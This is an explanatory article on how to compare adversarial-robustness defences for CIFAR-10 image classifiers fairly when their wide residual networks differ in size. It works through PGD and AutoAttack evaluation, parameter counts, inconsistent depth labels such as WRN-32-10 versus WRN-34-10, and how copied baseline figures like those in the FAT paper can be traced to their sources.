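# Comparing adversarial robustness methods fairly when their networks differ in width or depth

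## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and network size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. With photographs, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, puts the literature on defending against such inputs at more than 3,000 papers.

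A paper that proposes a new defence usually includes a table comparing the method's accuracy under attack with that of earlier methods, the baselines. The networks in the table often differ in width or depth. Larger networks tend to resist attacks better whatever the training method, so the gap between two results combines the effect of the method with the effect of network size, and a fair comparison has to separate them.

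Most of these tables use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, so one percentage point of test accuracy corresponds to 100 images.

### What the accuracy figures measure

A threat model states what the attacker may do. The usual one on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker see the whole network, weights included, and change each pixel by at most 8/255. A pixel consists of three colour values between 0 and 255, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1, so the limit allows each value to move up or down by eight levels. All 3,072 values in an image may move at once. In symbols, let $f_c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds when

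$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Some papers write the limit as 0.031, which is a hair smaller.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within the limit. Strictly, an image should count as robust only if no permitted perturbation would change the network's answer, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

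The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image, or from a random point close to it, and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is about the image. Its gradient shows which direction of change in each colour value makes the loss larger. The attack moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. Measured robust accuracy depends on the number of steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD standard, reports 50.0% robust accuracy under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20 for the same CIFAR-10 defence.

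Extra steps do not cure PGD's other weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two of them. One is the fixed step size. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy: when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes:

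- a PGD variant that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same variant with a loss that does not depend on how confident the network is;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models this way and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, and the largest on CIFAR-10 was from 66.9% to 26.93%. AutoAttack has since become the common test, though it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

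Papers report clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, sometimes in the same table. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 86.07% clean accuracy, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack for one network. On these figures, comparing one method's PGD-10 accuracy with another's AutoAttack accuracy would favour the first method by about four points, even if their networks were the same size.

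### Adversarial training

Most defences that have held up are forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that gives the largest loss on an image. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify it.

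In practice, training alternates between the two levels. For each batch of images, it runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), while later work commonly uses ten steps. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the procedure when the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still falls steadily during training. This plain form is called PGD-AT.

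Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with ten steps needs eleven such pairs of passes per weight update, while ordinary training needs one. Checking someone else's method by retraining it on a second network therefore takes a lot of compute.

The best-known variant of adversarial training is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It replaces the loss on attacked images with the loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))$, for the difference between the network's predictions on the clean image $x$ and on an attacked copy $x'$. The attack during training therefore searches for the copy that changes the prediction most, whether or not the prediction moves towards a wrong label.

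Increasing the weight $1/\lambda$ raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a weight of 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with a weight of 6. Reporting robust accuracy alone hides how much clean accuracy the method lost.

### Wide residual networks, parameters and FLOPs

Most of the networks in these tables are wide residual networks, a design that *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced for ordinary image classification. Their basic operation is the convolution, which slides a small filter (here 3 by 3 pixels) over the image and produces a new grid of values called a channel. Each layer has many filters and so produces many channels.

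The network begins with one convolution that produces 16 channels. Three stages follow, each a stack of residual blocks. A block contains two 3 by 3 convolutions, and it adds their output to its own input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l),$$

where $W_l$ stands for the block's weights. The convolutions thus only have to learn a correction to what came in, which makes deep stacks easier to train. The stages work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8, with $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels. The number $k$ is the width factor. At $k = 10$ the three stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. At the end the network averages each channel to a single number, and a final classifier turns those numbers into ten class scores.

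In the name WRN-$d$-$k$, $d$ is the nominal depth and $k$ is the width factor. WRN-28-10 has four blocks in each stage and WRN-34-10 has five. Papers use different rules for counting depth, so one network can appear under two names.

Parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and FLOPs (the arithmetic operations needed to classify one image) both measure the size of such a network. A 3 by 3 convolution with $c_{in}$ input channels and $c_{out}$ output channels has $9\,c_{in}c_{out}$ weights, so parameters grow in proportion to the number of blocks, while doubling the width multiplies them by about four. The depth-40 networks of Zagoruyko and Komodakis follow this closely, going from 0.6 million parameters at width factor $k=1$ to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million at $k=2$, 4 and 8.

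Unlike the parameter count, FLOPs depend on the size of the grid, because the network reuses each weight at every position. A typical convolution in the first stage of a width-10 network, with 160 channels in and out, has about 230,000 weights and applies them at 1,024 positions. Its counterpart in the last stage has sixteen times as many weights, about 3.7 million, but applies them at only 64 positions. Each convolution needs about 236 million multiplications. The last stage therefore has most of the parameters, while the computation is spread almost evenly over all three stages.

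In total, WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters and requires about 5.2 billion operations, counting a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one. Some tools count them as two, which doubles the operation count. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists 267 million parameters and 38.8 billion operations for WRN-70-16.

Parameter count and FLOPs usually rise together within this family, but across families a network with fewer parameters can need more FLOPs. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) lists MSRobNet-1000 with 3.16 million parameters and 1,019 million FLOPs, and the older VGG-16 with 14.73 million parameters and 626 million FLOPs.

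### Why adversarial training seemed to need large networks

The belief that robustness requires a large network goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who illustrated their argument with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. If an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, a robust boundary must leave every square entirely on the correct side. The straight line cuts through some of the squares, so the robust boundary has to bend around them. A network with few parameters may be able to represent the straight line but not the bent boundary. By this argument, a network big enough to classify clean images can still be too small to classify them robustly.

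"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" first tests the effect of network size on handwritten digits, starting with a tiny network that has two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned the digits well enough in ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. As capacity grew, the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimizes fell.

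For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider, with 160, 320 and 640 filters in its three stages. They found the same pattern and suggested using still larger networks to improve their results. This is fairly weak evidence about the effect of size, because they compared only two networks, which differed roughly a hundredfold in parameters (the count grows with the square of width), and did not vary depth.

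The wide network became popular anyway. Zhang and colleagues reported using the same architecture, which they called WRN-34-10, and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) observed that most CIFAR-10 work used either WRN-34-10 or WRN-28-10. That paper's experiments supported the view that larger models are more robust, and suggested that a deeper network can do better than a wider one with the same number of parameters.

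Others have found exceptions to the rule that larger networks are more robust. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained 125 variants of WRN-34-10 with different numbers of blocks in each stage. Adding parameters did not reliably raise robust accuracy, and shrinking the last stage, which holds most of them, could raise it. They still held that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training. In 2022, Huang, Lu and colleagues saw no clear consensus in the literature on how depth and width affect robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across a wide range of vision models, attacks succeed less often as parameter counts rise. However, its size comparison averages over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are very different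 from PGD on CIFAR-10.

So a larger network is usually an advantage, but nobody can read the size of the advantage off the parameter count.

### Two readings of one gap

As an invented example, suppose a paper reports 53.0% robust accuracy for a new method on a small network, alongside a 54.0% baseline from a much larger one. The attack, the training data and the rest of the training recipe are the same for both.

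| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| New method, as published | 53.0% | no figure |
| Baseline, as published | no figure | 54.0% |
| Baseline, if size matters a lot | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Baseline, if size matters little | 53.5% | 54.0% |

The size effect is the change in the baseline's robust accuracy from the small network to the large one, and the method effect is the new method's robust accuracy minus the baseline's when both use the small network. The published gap is the method effect minus the size effect, which here is −1.0 points. If the larger network adds 4.0 points to the baseline's robust accuracy, the new method is 3.0 points better than the baseline on the small network, even though the table shows it behind. If the larger network adds only 0.5 points, the new method is 0.5 points worse, and its smaller network explains only part of the published gap. The published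 results are consistent with both cases because they don't include the baseline's robust accuracy on the small network.

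## Check which network produced each number

Separating the effect of network size from the effect of the method requires knowing how large both networks are, and the names in a results table are an unreliable guide. For example, WRN-32-10 and WRN-34-10 can refer to networks of the same depth. In the public code behind two well-known sets of WRN-32-10 results, the network has five residual blocks in each stage, as WRN-34-10 does. The names differ because researchers use two rules for counting depth.

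### Two rules for counting depth

A network with three stages, $n$ blocks per stage and two 3 by 3 convolutions per block has $6n$ convolutions inside its blocks. The two rules differ in which other layers they count.

The rule for wide residual networks adds four convolutions. One is the convolution at the very start. The other three sit on the shortcuts, the paths that carry a block's input past its convolutions to the addition at the end. That addition only works if both sides have the same number of channels, and the first block of each stage changes that number. A 1 by 1 convolution on the shortcut, which mixes the channels at each position without looking at neighbouring pixels, makes the two sides match. The depth is therefore

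$$d = 6n + 4,$$

so four blocks per stage give 28 and five give 34. No whole number of blocks gives 32. Huang and colleagues describe WRN-34-10 in the same way, as three stages of five blocks plus four fixed convolutional layers. The plain wide networks on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 had depths of 28, 34, 40, 70, 82, 94 and 106, and all of these fit the rule.

The older rule comes from the first residual networks for CIFAR-10. As MosaicML's *CIFAR ResNet* documentation describes them, they have one 3 by 3 convolution followed by a stack of $6n$ layers, $2n$ for each grid size. The final classifier is one more layer, and the shortcuts in the original design have no weights, so they do not count. That gives

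$$d = 6n + 2,$$

and five blocks per stage now give 32.

This suggests that WRN-32-10 and WRN-34-10 may both have five blocks per stage and differ mainly in whether the three shortcuts contain convolutions, but only the code can confirm it.

### What the code builds

The name WRN-32-10 comes from the network used for PGD-AT. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a CIFAR-10 challenge, a public contest to attack a network they had trained. Their README describes the network as having "five residual units and a fully connected layer" and being derived from the "w32-10 wide" variant in the TensorFlow model repository. Five units cannot be split evenly across three stages, so the phrase presumably means five per stage.

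In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) used a network they call Wide-Resnet 32-10, with the standard training settings of Madry and colleagues. Their method saves time by using one backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. In the released code, each stage starts with a block that changes the number of channels, followed by four more blocks. The shortcuts have no weights. They fill new channels with zeros and average neighbouring pixels where the grid shrinks. The 32 layers with weights are one initial convolution, thirty convolutions in the blocks and one classifier.

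So the hypothesis holds for this code. It very probably holds for the original PGD-AT network too, because the TensorFlow code that network derives from has the same zero-padded shortcuts. The "Free" network still differs from a standard WRN-34-10 in two ways. Between convolutions, it multiplies negative values by 0.1, while the standard network sets them to zero (the ReLU activation function). Its shortcuts into the second and third stages also branch off at a slightly different point. Neither difference affects the number of parameters, but either might affect the results.

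The code for Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), a 2020 method that stops the training attack early, does not fit the hypothesis. It contains a class called `Wide_ResNet_Madry`, which computes the number of blocks as

$$n = \frac{\text{depth} - 2}{6},$$

and the main training script passes it a depth of 32. That gives five blocks per stage, as expected. But the blocks do include the 1 by 1 shortcut convolutions. By the usual rule for wide networks, this "WRN-32-10" has 34 convolutions and is simply WRN-34-10.

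The same repository has a second class, `Wide_ResNet`, which uses $(\text{depth}-4)/6$. The scripts that combine FAT with TRADES and with MART, another variant of adversarial training, pass this class a depth of 34 and label the result WRN-34-10. Both classes apply the same layers in the same order, from the first convolution to the class scores, so any difference between the networks that these scripts train must come from something other than size. The FAT paper may also have taken baselines from elsewhere, and those could differ in size.

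### Counting the parameters of WRN-34-10

A parameter count shows how little the three shortcut convolutions matter. Besides the $9\,c_{in}c_{out}$ weights of each 3 by 3 convolution, it needs three facts about the layers:

- a 1 by 1 convolution has $c_{in}c_{out}$ weights;
- batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel, has two parameters per channel, and one such layer precedes every 3 by 3 convolution in a block;
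- the classifier has one weight for each pair of channel and class, plus one extra number per class.

Each stage has ten 3 by 3 convolutions. The first one changes the number of channels and the other nine keep it constant.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in and out | 16 → 160 | 160 → 320 | 320 → 640 |
| First 3 by 3 convolution | 23,040 | 460,800 | 1,843,200 |
| Nine other 3 by 3 convolutions | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 33,177,600 |
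| 1 by 1 shortcut convolution | 2,560 | 51,200 | 204,800 |
| Batch normalization | 2,912 | 6,080 | 12,160 |
| Stage total | 2,102,112 | 8,812,480 | 35,237,760 |

The initial convolution, from 3 colour channels to 16, adds $9 \times 3 \times 16 = 432$ weights. The final batch normalization adds 1,280 parameters, and the classifier adds $640 \times 10 + 10 = 6{,}410$. This brings the total to 46,160,474 parameters.

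The three shortcut convolutions have 258,560 parameters. Without them, the network has 45,901,914 parameters, or 0.56% fewer. It also needs about 29 million fewer multiplications per image, out of 6.66 billion, a reduction of 0.4%.

Going from five blocks per stage to four removes about 37 times as many parameters as the shortcut convolutions account for. An ordinary block has 461,440 parameters in the first stage, 1,844,480 in the second and 7,375,360 in the third. Subtracting one of each from WRN-34-10 leaves 36,479,194, the count for WRN-28-10, which is 21% lower.

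The same arithmetic reproduces published counts for networks whose stages differ in depth or width factor. Huang and colleagues report 22.19 million parameters for a version of WRN-34-10 with nine, seven and one blocks in its stages, and adding and removing blocks as above gives 22,193,754. They report 17.05 million for a version whose last stage has width factor 4, and recalculating that stage with 256 channels gives 17,050,970.

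### When depth 32 builds a 28-layer network

The otherwise harmless difference between the two names matters if someone sets the depth to 32 in code that follows the $6n+4$ rule, as code for wide networks usually does. The rule gives $(32-4)/6 \approx 4.67$ blocks per stage. If the program discards the fraction, it builds four blocks per stage, and the result is WRN-28-10 labeled as WRN-32-10.

The usual protection is an `assert` statement that stops the program unless depth minus 4 is a multiple of 6. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.model.wrn*, part of a software library that includes a wide residual network, has this check. It then divides the difference by 6 and discards any remainder. Without the check, a depth of 32 would produce four blocks and no error message. The FAT code also checks the depth, then uses ordinary division and later rounds the result down to a whole number.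 Anyone who copies the class without the check gets the smaller network, as does anyone who runs Python with its optimization flag, `-O`, which skips every `assert`.

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat a WRN-32-10 baseline, gets the 28-layer network this way and compares it with a published WRN-34-10 figure. The two networks differ by 9.7 million parameters, but a reader of the results table would see only a trivial difference in depth between the names.

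The opposite mistake is also possible, because a parameter count can include parameters that are never used to classify an image. The `Wide_ResNet` class in the FAT code creates a second copy of the first stage, called `sub_block1`, but never sends an image through it. The copy adds 2,102,112 parameters, so counting every parameter gives 48,262,586, which is 4.6% too many. The class `Wide_ResNet_Madry` has the corresponding line commented out. Comparing the two counts would make the "34" network look larger, although both networks do the same computation.

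The "Free" code has a different version of this problem. During training, it stores the attack's perturbation as a trainable variable with 3,072 values per image. A batch of 128 images has 393,216 of these values, more than the three shortcut convolutions contain. The network built for evaluation doesn't include them.

| Network at width factor 10 | Blocks per stage | Count |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, or depth 32 with the fraction discarded | 4 | 36,479,194 |
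| Zero-padded shortcuts, as in the "Free" code | 5 | 45,901,914 |
| Standard WRN-34-10, or `Wide_ResNet_Madry` at depth 32 | 5 | 46,160,474 |
| `Wide_ResNet` at depth 34, with its unused stage | 5 | 48,262,586 |

### How one network acquires several names

Labels change as results move from paper to paper. RobustBench lists the models from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and *Adversarial Training for Free!* as WideResNet-34-10, but both papers give the depth as 32.

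The relabelling is older than the current leaderboard, since the TRADES paper already called this architecture WRN-34-10. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Appendix for: Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, also list the PGD-AT network as Wide ResNet-34-10. They evaluated defences with the original code and trained weights, so only the network's label had changed, not its depth.

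Comments in code can also become outdated. In the "Free" code, a comment next to the lines that set the channel numbers refers to a "w28-10" network. The comment is apparently left over from the TensorFlow example on which the file is based. Another comment recommends nine residual units, but the loops below it build five per stage. The paper gives a depth of 32, the first comment 28 and the leaderboard 34, for what appears to be one architecture.

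Listing the PGD-AT model's depth as 34 overstates its size by about half a percent, which is hardly worth correcting in a comparison of accuracy. A misread label can still lead to a wrong explanation, though. Shafahi and colleagues discuss a competing method, YOPO (*You Only Propagate Once*), whose CIFAR-10 results come from WRN-34-10 with batches of 256 images. They call this network "wider" and report that both the network and the larger batch increase robustness. But the 10 at the end of both networks' names is the width factor, so they are equally wide.

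For a direct comparison, they trained their own method on WRN-34-10 with the larger batch and reached 48.03% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.31% on WRN-32-10 with the same number of repeats per batch. If their WRN-34-10 is the standard one, it has the same number of blocks as the WRN-32-10, plus the three shortcut convolutions and perhaps a different activation function. A reader who took "wider" literally would probably attribute too much of the 1.7-point gain to network size.

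### Names that leave out part of the network

Other architectures have their own ambiguities. ResNet-18 follows neither of the rules above. Its 18 layers are an initial convolution, sixteen convolutions in four stages of two blocks each, and a classifier. RobustBench lists some models as ResNet-18 and others as PreActResNet-18, which applies batch normalization and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. A common CIFAR-10 implementation of ResNet-18 has 11,173,962 parameters, and a PreActResNet-18 that ends with batch normalization has 11,172,170. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means readers can't tell the two architectures apart from a rounded parameter count.

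A ResNet-18 written for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, can cause more trouble because you can't distinguish it from the CIFAR-10 version by matching names or approximate parameter counts. It shrinks the image twice before the first block, so a CIFAR-10 image enters that block as an 8 by 8 grid instead of 32 by 32. With ten output classes, it has 11,181,642 parameters, nearly the same as the CIFAR-10 version, but does only about a fifteenth of the computation.

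ResNet-32 is also on the leaderboard and is easy to confuse with WRN-32-10. It has five blocks per stage but a hundredth of the parameters, about 0.46 million, because its width factor is 1.

Some labels record a change to the design. WideResNet-28-10-PSSiLU has a different activation function from the usual WRN-28-10. WideResNet-34-R comes from Huang and colleagues, who set depth and width separately for each stage, and its label has no width factor. A single depth and width cannot describe such networks. Their version with nine, seven and one blocks in its stages has 38 convolutions by the usual rule, but less than half the parameters of WRN-34-10.

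Important information about a network is sometimes in a note beside its label. On RobustBench, one WideResNet-28-10 entry is a compressed model with many of its weights pruned. Simple code for counting parameters usually includes pruned weights, because they remain in the arrays as zeros. Another entry, labeled ResNet-50, is an ensemble of three models, so its parameter count and computation are about three times those of a single ResNet-50.

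### From a name to a confirmed network

Checking a network takes much less time than retraining it. For a figure that matters to the comparison, the following steps are usually enough.

1. **Open the model code.** Start from the training script and find the line that creates the network, since a class's default settings may not be the ones the authors used. The default depth of `Wide_ResNet_Madry` is 34, which would fail the class's own check; the FAT script replaces it with 32.

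2. **Count the blocks.** Build the network and print its layers. Write down the number of blocks in each stage, the channels, the form of the shortcuts and the activation function. Ignore the comments, and check that the network uses every layer it creates.

3. **Count the parameters.** In PyTorch, the software behind the FAT code, `sum(p.numel() for p in model.parameters())` gives the total. Compare it with a count by hand and account for any difference. If a paper has no public code but gives a parameter count, 36.5 million and 46.2 million are easy to tell apart. A figure rounded to 46 million fits a five-block network with or without shortcut convolutions.

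4. **Compare with the checkpoint.** A checkpoint is the file of weights saved from training, and it is better evidence than code that somebody may have edited later. Load it with strict matching, so that the program reports any missing or unexpected weights. Weights that the FAT script saves as WRN-32-10 should fit pytorch-ood's class at depth 34 and width factor 10, because the names and shapes of the layers agree. The FAT script puts `module.` in front of each name, which has to come off first.

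5. **Check that the checkpoint produced the figure.** Measure its clean accuracy, which involves no attack and so should match the published value to within a few images.

The total in step 4 can be too high because checkpoints also store values that aren't parameters. For WRN-34-10, these include 22,432 running averages for batch normalization and, in recent versions of PyTorch, one counter for each of the 31 normalization layers. Some checkpoints also store the optimizer's record of past updates, which can double the apparent size of the network.

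Step 5 matters because one repository can hold several trained copies of the same network. Madry and colleagues released an adversarially trained public model and, later, the "secret" model from their challenge. Shafahi and colleagues measured 45.84% robust accuracy for the public model under PGD-20, while the challenge leaderboard gives 47.04% for the secret model under a 20-step PGD attack. Reported clean accuracies also differ, with 87.25% in the "Free" paper and 87.14% on RobustBench. This gap of eleven test images is small enough to ignore when comparing methods, but larger than one would expect from the same weights and image preprocessing. The README includes a SHA-256 digest (a fingerprint of the file) for the secret model, so anyone can confirm that they have the right weights.

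## Trace where the baseline numbers come from

A baseline figure depends on the training recipe and the attack as well as the network's size. Researchers can copy the figure from an earlier paper, attack a network that an earlier group released, or train a new network with the earlier method. A copied figure reflects the earlier paper's recipe and attack. Attacking a released network replaces the attack but keeps the recipe, so only retraining lets researchers control both.

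Authors who copy baseline numbers often say so in a footnote. If they don't, the table usually has clues. Copied rows tend to lack the error ranges that the new method has, and they have dashes in the columns for attacks that the earlier paper didn't run. The best clue is a row that matches an older paper in every digit, because retraining a network almost never reproduces its exact accuracy under several attacks.

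### The setups that papers reuse

Many copied baselines come from a few setups, including two already mentioned, the network of Mądry and colleagues and the WRN-34-10 of the TRADES paper. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Carmon and colleagues (2019), trained WRN-28-10 with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Rice, Wong and Kolter, worked mainly with PreActResNet-18 but also trained a WRN-34-20. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* and a 2021 follow-up by Rebuffi and colleagues, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used WRN-28-10 and the much larger WRN-70-16. Work on training with less compute, such as *Fast is Better than Free* by Wong, Rice and Kolter, mostly uses versions of ResNet-18.

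In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the 50,000 training images, or through 50,000 images when the training set includes extra ones. A restart repeats the attack from another random starting point.

| Network | Extra data | Training length | Test attack | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "w32-10 wide" (WRN-32-10) | none | about 200 epochs | PGD-20, step 2/255 | Mądry and colleagues |
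| WRN-34-10 | none | 100 epochs | PGD-20, step 0.003 | TRADES paper |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled images | 200 epochs | PGD with restarts | Carmon and colleagues |
| PreActResNet-18, WRN-34-20 | none | up to 200 epochs, keeping the best checkpoint | PGD-10, later AutoAttack | Rice and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 | none, 500,000 unlabelled or a million synthetic images | varies between experiments | AutoAttack plus a further PGD attack | *Uncovering the Limits*; Rebuffi and colleagues |
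| PreActResNet-18, fast training | none | 15 epochs | PGD-50 with ten restarts | Wong and colleagues |

These setups spread for different reasons. TRADES came with public code and trained networks, so anyone could rerun the script or attack the same weights. Mądry and colleagues published the training code and architecture for their *cifar10 challenge* but at first kept the weights secret, so other groups could quote the network's accuracy or train a copy but couldn't run PGD on the original.

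PreActResNet-18 is popular largely because it needs only about a twelfth of the operations of WRN-34-10. Rice and colleagues used it to study robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls during the later part of training. Such a study needs many full-length runs. They also released their networks, which Croce and Hein had evaluated with AutoAttack by April 2020, giving later papers a figure to cite. Papers whose main results use a wide network often run their side experiments on ResNet-18, as the TRADES paper did to study the weight of its penalty.

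WRN-70-16 needs nearly six times the operations of WRN-34-10, and its best results also come from training on very large synthetic datasets. Few groups have the compute to repeat such a run, so the others download the trained network or copy its published result.

The choice of networks has changed less than the data. As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard still listed baselines of depth 28, 34 and 70, though it keeps old entries and so is weaker evidence of what new papers train. Among its high entries from 2024, one combines a ResNet-152 with a WRN-70-16 and uses 50 million synthetic images, and another uses 20 million. Neither is a sensible baseline for a method trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, even if the networks match.

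Even on the leaderboard, a reader has to choose the right column. MeanSparse, a 2024 entry, adds an operation to a 70-16 network that another group had trained. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 72.08% under standard AutoAttack but 68.94% under an attack adapted to the added operation. Using the first figure as a baseline sets the next method's target 3.1 points too high.

### Following one baseline back to its source

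FAT is a useful case because its authors name their sources. It ends each training attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, so the network learns from milder attacks. At first it stops immediately, and later in training it allows one or two further steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, compare it with three earlier methods on a network they call WRN-32-10. (The first author is not the Zhang of the TRADES paper.)

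One of the three is plain PGD-AT. Another, curriculum adversarial training (CAT), increases the number of PGD steps as training goes on. The third is dynamic adversarial training (DAT), from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. DAT measures how much room for improvement the attack still has on each image:

$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle.$$

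Here $x^0$ is the original image, $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. The value is zero if every colour value has moved to the limit in the direction of the gradient, or if the gradient is zero. DAT stops attacking an image once this value is below a threshold, which it gradually lowers to zero during training.

The FAT paper's first table has these results, in percent. FGSM takes a single gradient step as large as the perturbation limit. C&W here means 30 steps of PGD with a loss that compares the true class's score with the highest other score.

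| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | Origin of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 | DAT paper |
| CAT | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 | DAT paper |
| DAT | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 | DAT paper |
| FAT, training limit 8/255 | 89.34 | 65.52 | 46.13 | 46.82 | five new runs |
| FAT, training limit 16/255 | 87.00 | 65.94 | 49.86 | 48.65 | five new runs |

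The PGD-AT row is older than the DAT paper. All four of its figures match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, as does the 95.2% clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues give for the same network after ordinary training. The 45.80 therefore almost certainly passed through two papers before reaching the FAT table. The origin of the CAT row is less clear, because Wang and colleagues don't say beside their table whether they trained that network or got it from elsewhere.

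The TRADES paper gives a different figure for PGD-AT, 47.04% under PGD-20, alongside the same 87.30% clean accuracy. The challenge leaderboard lists the same 47.04% for the secret network, so the row may combine measurements of two networks. FAT at the smaller training limit beats PGD-AT if the baseline is 45.80% but not if it is 47.04%.

Wang and colleagues describe the network as a WideResNet ten times wider than the standard one, trained with the settings of Mądry and colleagues. They don't give a depth there. The label WRN-32-10 in the FAT table is a reasonable inference from those settings, but readers would have to check the DAT code to be sure.

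The training recipe is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues trained a small network for 120 epochs with ten attack steps, while Mądry and colleagues used seven steps. "The same settings" could mean only the architecture, or also the number of attack steps, the learning rate and the training length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained FAT for 120 epochs and reported the last checkpoint, so their recipe may or may not match the one used for the DAT figure.

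The PGD-20 attack does seem to match. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point and took steps of 2 within a limit of 8. The FAT paper also used a random start and steps of a quarter of the limit.

The FGSM column probably mixes two versions of the attack. The 2017 and 2019 papers both define FGSM as one step from the original image, but the released FAT code first moves every colour value by a random amount. This weakens the attack because about half the values move away from the direction of the step and then can't reach the limit in one step. In the FAT authors' tests on a released TRADES network, accuracy under FGSM was 61.06% without the random start and 67.00% with it. A similar difference would account for most of the 9.4 points by which FAT appears to beat PGD-AT under FGSM.

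PGD-20 is the only column left to rely on. With the usual training limit, FAT is 0.33 points above PGD-AT and 2.57 below DAT, and its clean accuracy is two points higher than PGD-AT's. The standard deviation over FAT's five runs is 0.409 points, so the robust accuracies of FAT and PGD-AT are indistinguishable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give 0.049 in the README of the released code, presumably because someone swapped two digits. A reader who used that figure would conclude that FAT had a small but clear advantage over PGD-AT.

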